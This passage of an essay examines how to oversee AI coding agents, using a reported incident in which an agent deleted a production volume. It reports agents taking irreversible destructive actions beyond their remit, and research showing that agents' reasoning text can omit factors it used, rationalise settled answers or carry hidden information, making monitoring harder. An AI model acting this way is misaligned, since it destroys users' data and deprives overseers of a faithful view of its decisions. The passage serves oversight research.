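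The information in the approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. The PocketOS command contained a volume ID but no mention of production, so even an attentive developer could have approved it. A developer would have been much less likely to approve a request without checking if it read "production uses this volume, and its backups will also be deleted", but the monitor needs to query the platform to write this.

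Anthropic's study of autonomy found that experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting suits long tasks in which mistakes develop gradually, but it would hardly have helped against a deletion that took nine seconds.

### Can an agent's reasoning reveal its assumptions?

An agent could list its own assumptions, either in the reasoning it generates before acting or when asked. The list is useful only if it reflects what determines the agent's actions.

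*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides evidence that a false statement in an agent's reasoning can cause a wrong action. An agent had to move log files but leave locked ones alone. The researchers created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the agent the reasoning from the unlocked version when the file was locked. One small model, Qwen3-8B, moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and another, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 41 of 104. With the correct reasoning, neither model moved a locked file. Statements in an agent's reasoning are therefore worth checking before it acts.

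Explanations also help to predict behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of their errors, but 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of non-intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

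Results are less encouraging when researchers test for omission by putting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions using it. A 2025 study, summarised in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), found that reasoning models mentioned using the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. A 2026 study of 12 models with downloadable weights found faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%.

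*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning text can mislead. The model may justify an answer it has already settled on, the text may accompany a computation without describing it, or the wording may carry hidden information. The problem may be growing. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained readable and informative.

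Even perfectly faithful reasoning would leave out any condition the agent never considered, which is the blind-spot problem from the experiments with self-questioning agents. The assumptions an agent states are worth adding to a list of things to check, but an agent's failure to state an assumption is no evidence that the plan doesn't depend on it.

Auto mode's designers went further and removed the agent's text from the reviewing model's input, so that this text couldn't lead the model to approve an action. Including the agent's text and the results of tool calls had made the reviewing model worse at catching overreach.

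### Does the method transfer?

The PocketOS case supports the transfer in several ways. The goal of keeping production data applies to every task, so engineers can analyse it once, before any plan exists. Queries take little effort, and their answers can be more trustworthy than the London ambulance records. A crew's real position could differ from the one in the database, but Railway's record of which environment uses a volume is presumably the same record its software relies on to manage that volume.

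Language models could also draft domain properties from documentation. The warning about backups, for example, needs little rewording to become property 3. Someone would then have to test the drafts against the platform, because documentation can contradict itself, as the pages about environments do.

Some useful rules don't require knowledge of the platform. Under one rule from Barke and Murali, an agent may delete a resource only if its session record shows that the agent owns it. Another requires that the belief justifying an irreversible action follow from earlier plans in the record. Either rule could have stopped the PocketOS deletion if a program outside the agent had enforced it.

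The main argument against transfer is that the domain changes. Railway changed property 5 within about a week of the incident. In August, a customer reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the same delete command returned a success message but left the volume in place. A monitor that still used April's properties would treat a recoverable deletion as final and a success message as proof that the volume was gone. Barke and Murali point out that the agent may also revise its memory, instructions or code during a run, so engineers can't analyse a fixed program in advance.

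Nobody can draw an obstacle tree for every plan an agent makes on the fly. Engineers also have little research to guide them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* surveys 355 papers, and requirements engineering accounts for the smallest share of their contributions.

The tree for the PocketOS deletion hardly depends on the agent's plan, because every plan that includes the delete command relies on the same conditions. The tree would be the same if the agent had wanted to save disk space or tidy up old files. Engineers could therefore analyse each destructive command on a platform once and attach the checks to the command. There are far fewer such commands than possible plans, and when the platform changes, engineers would need to reanalyse only the commands affected.

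This approach misses failures caused by the order of otherwise acceptable steps. For instance, the benchmark agent that dropped a backup during a database migration might have passed every check on the delete command because the live data still existed at that moment, so finding that obstacle requires examining the whole plan.
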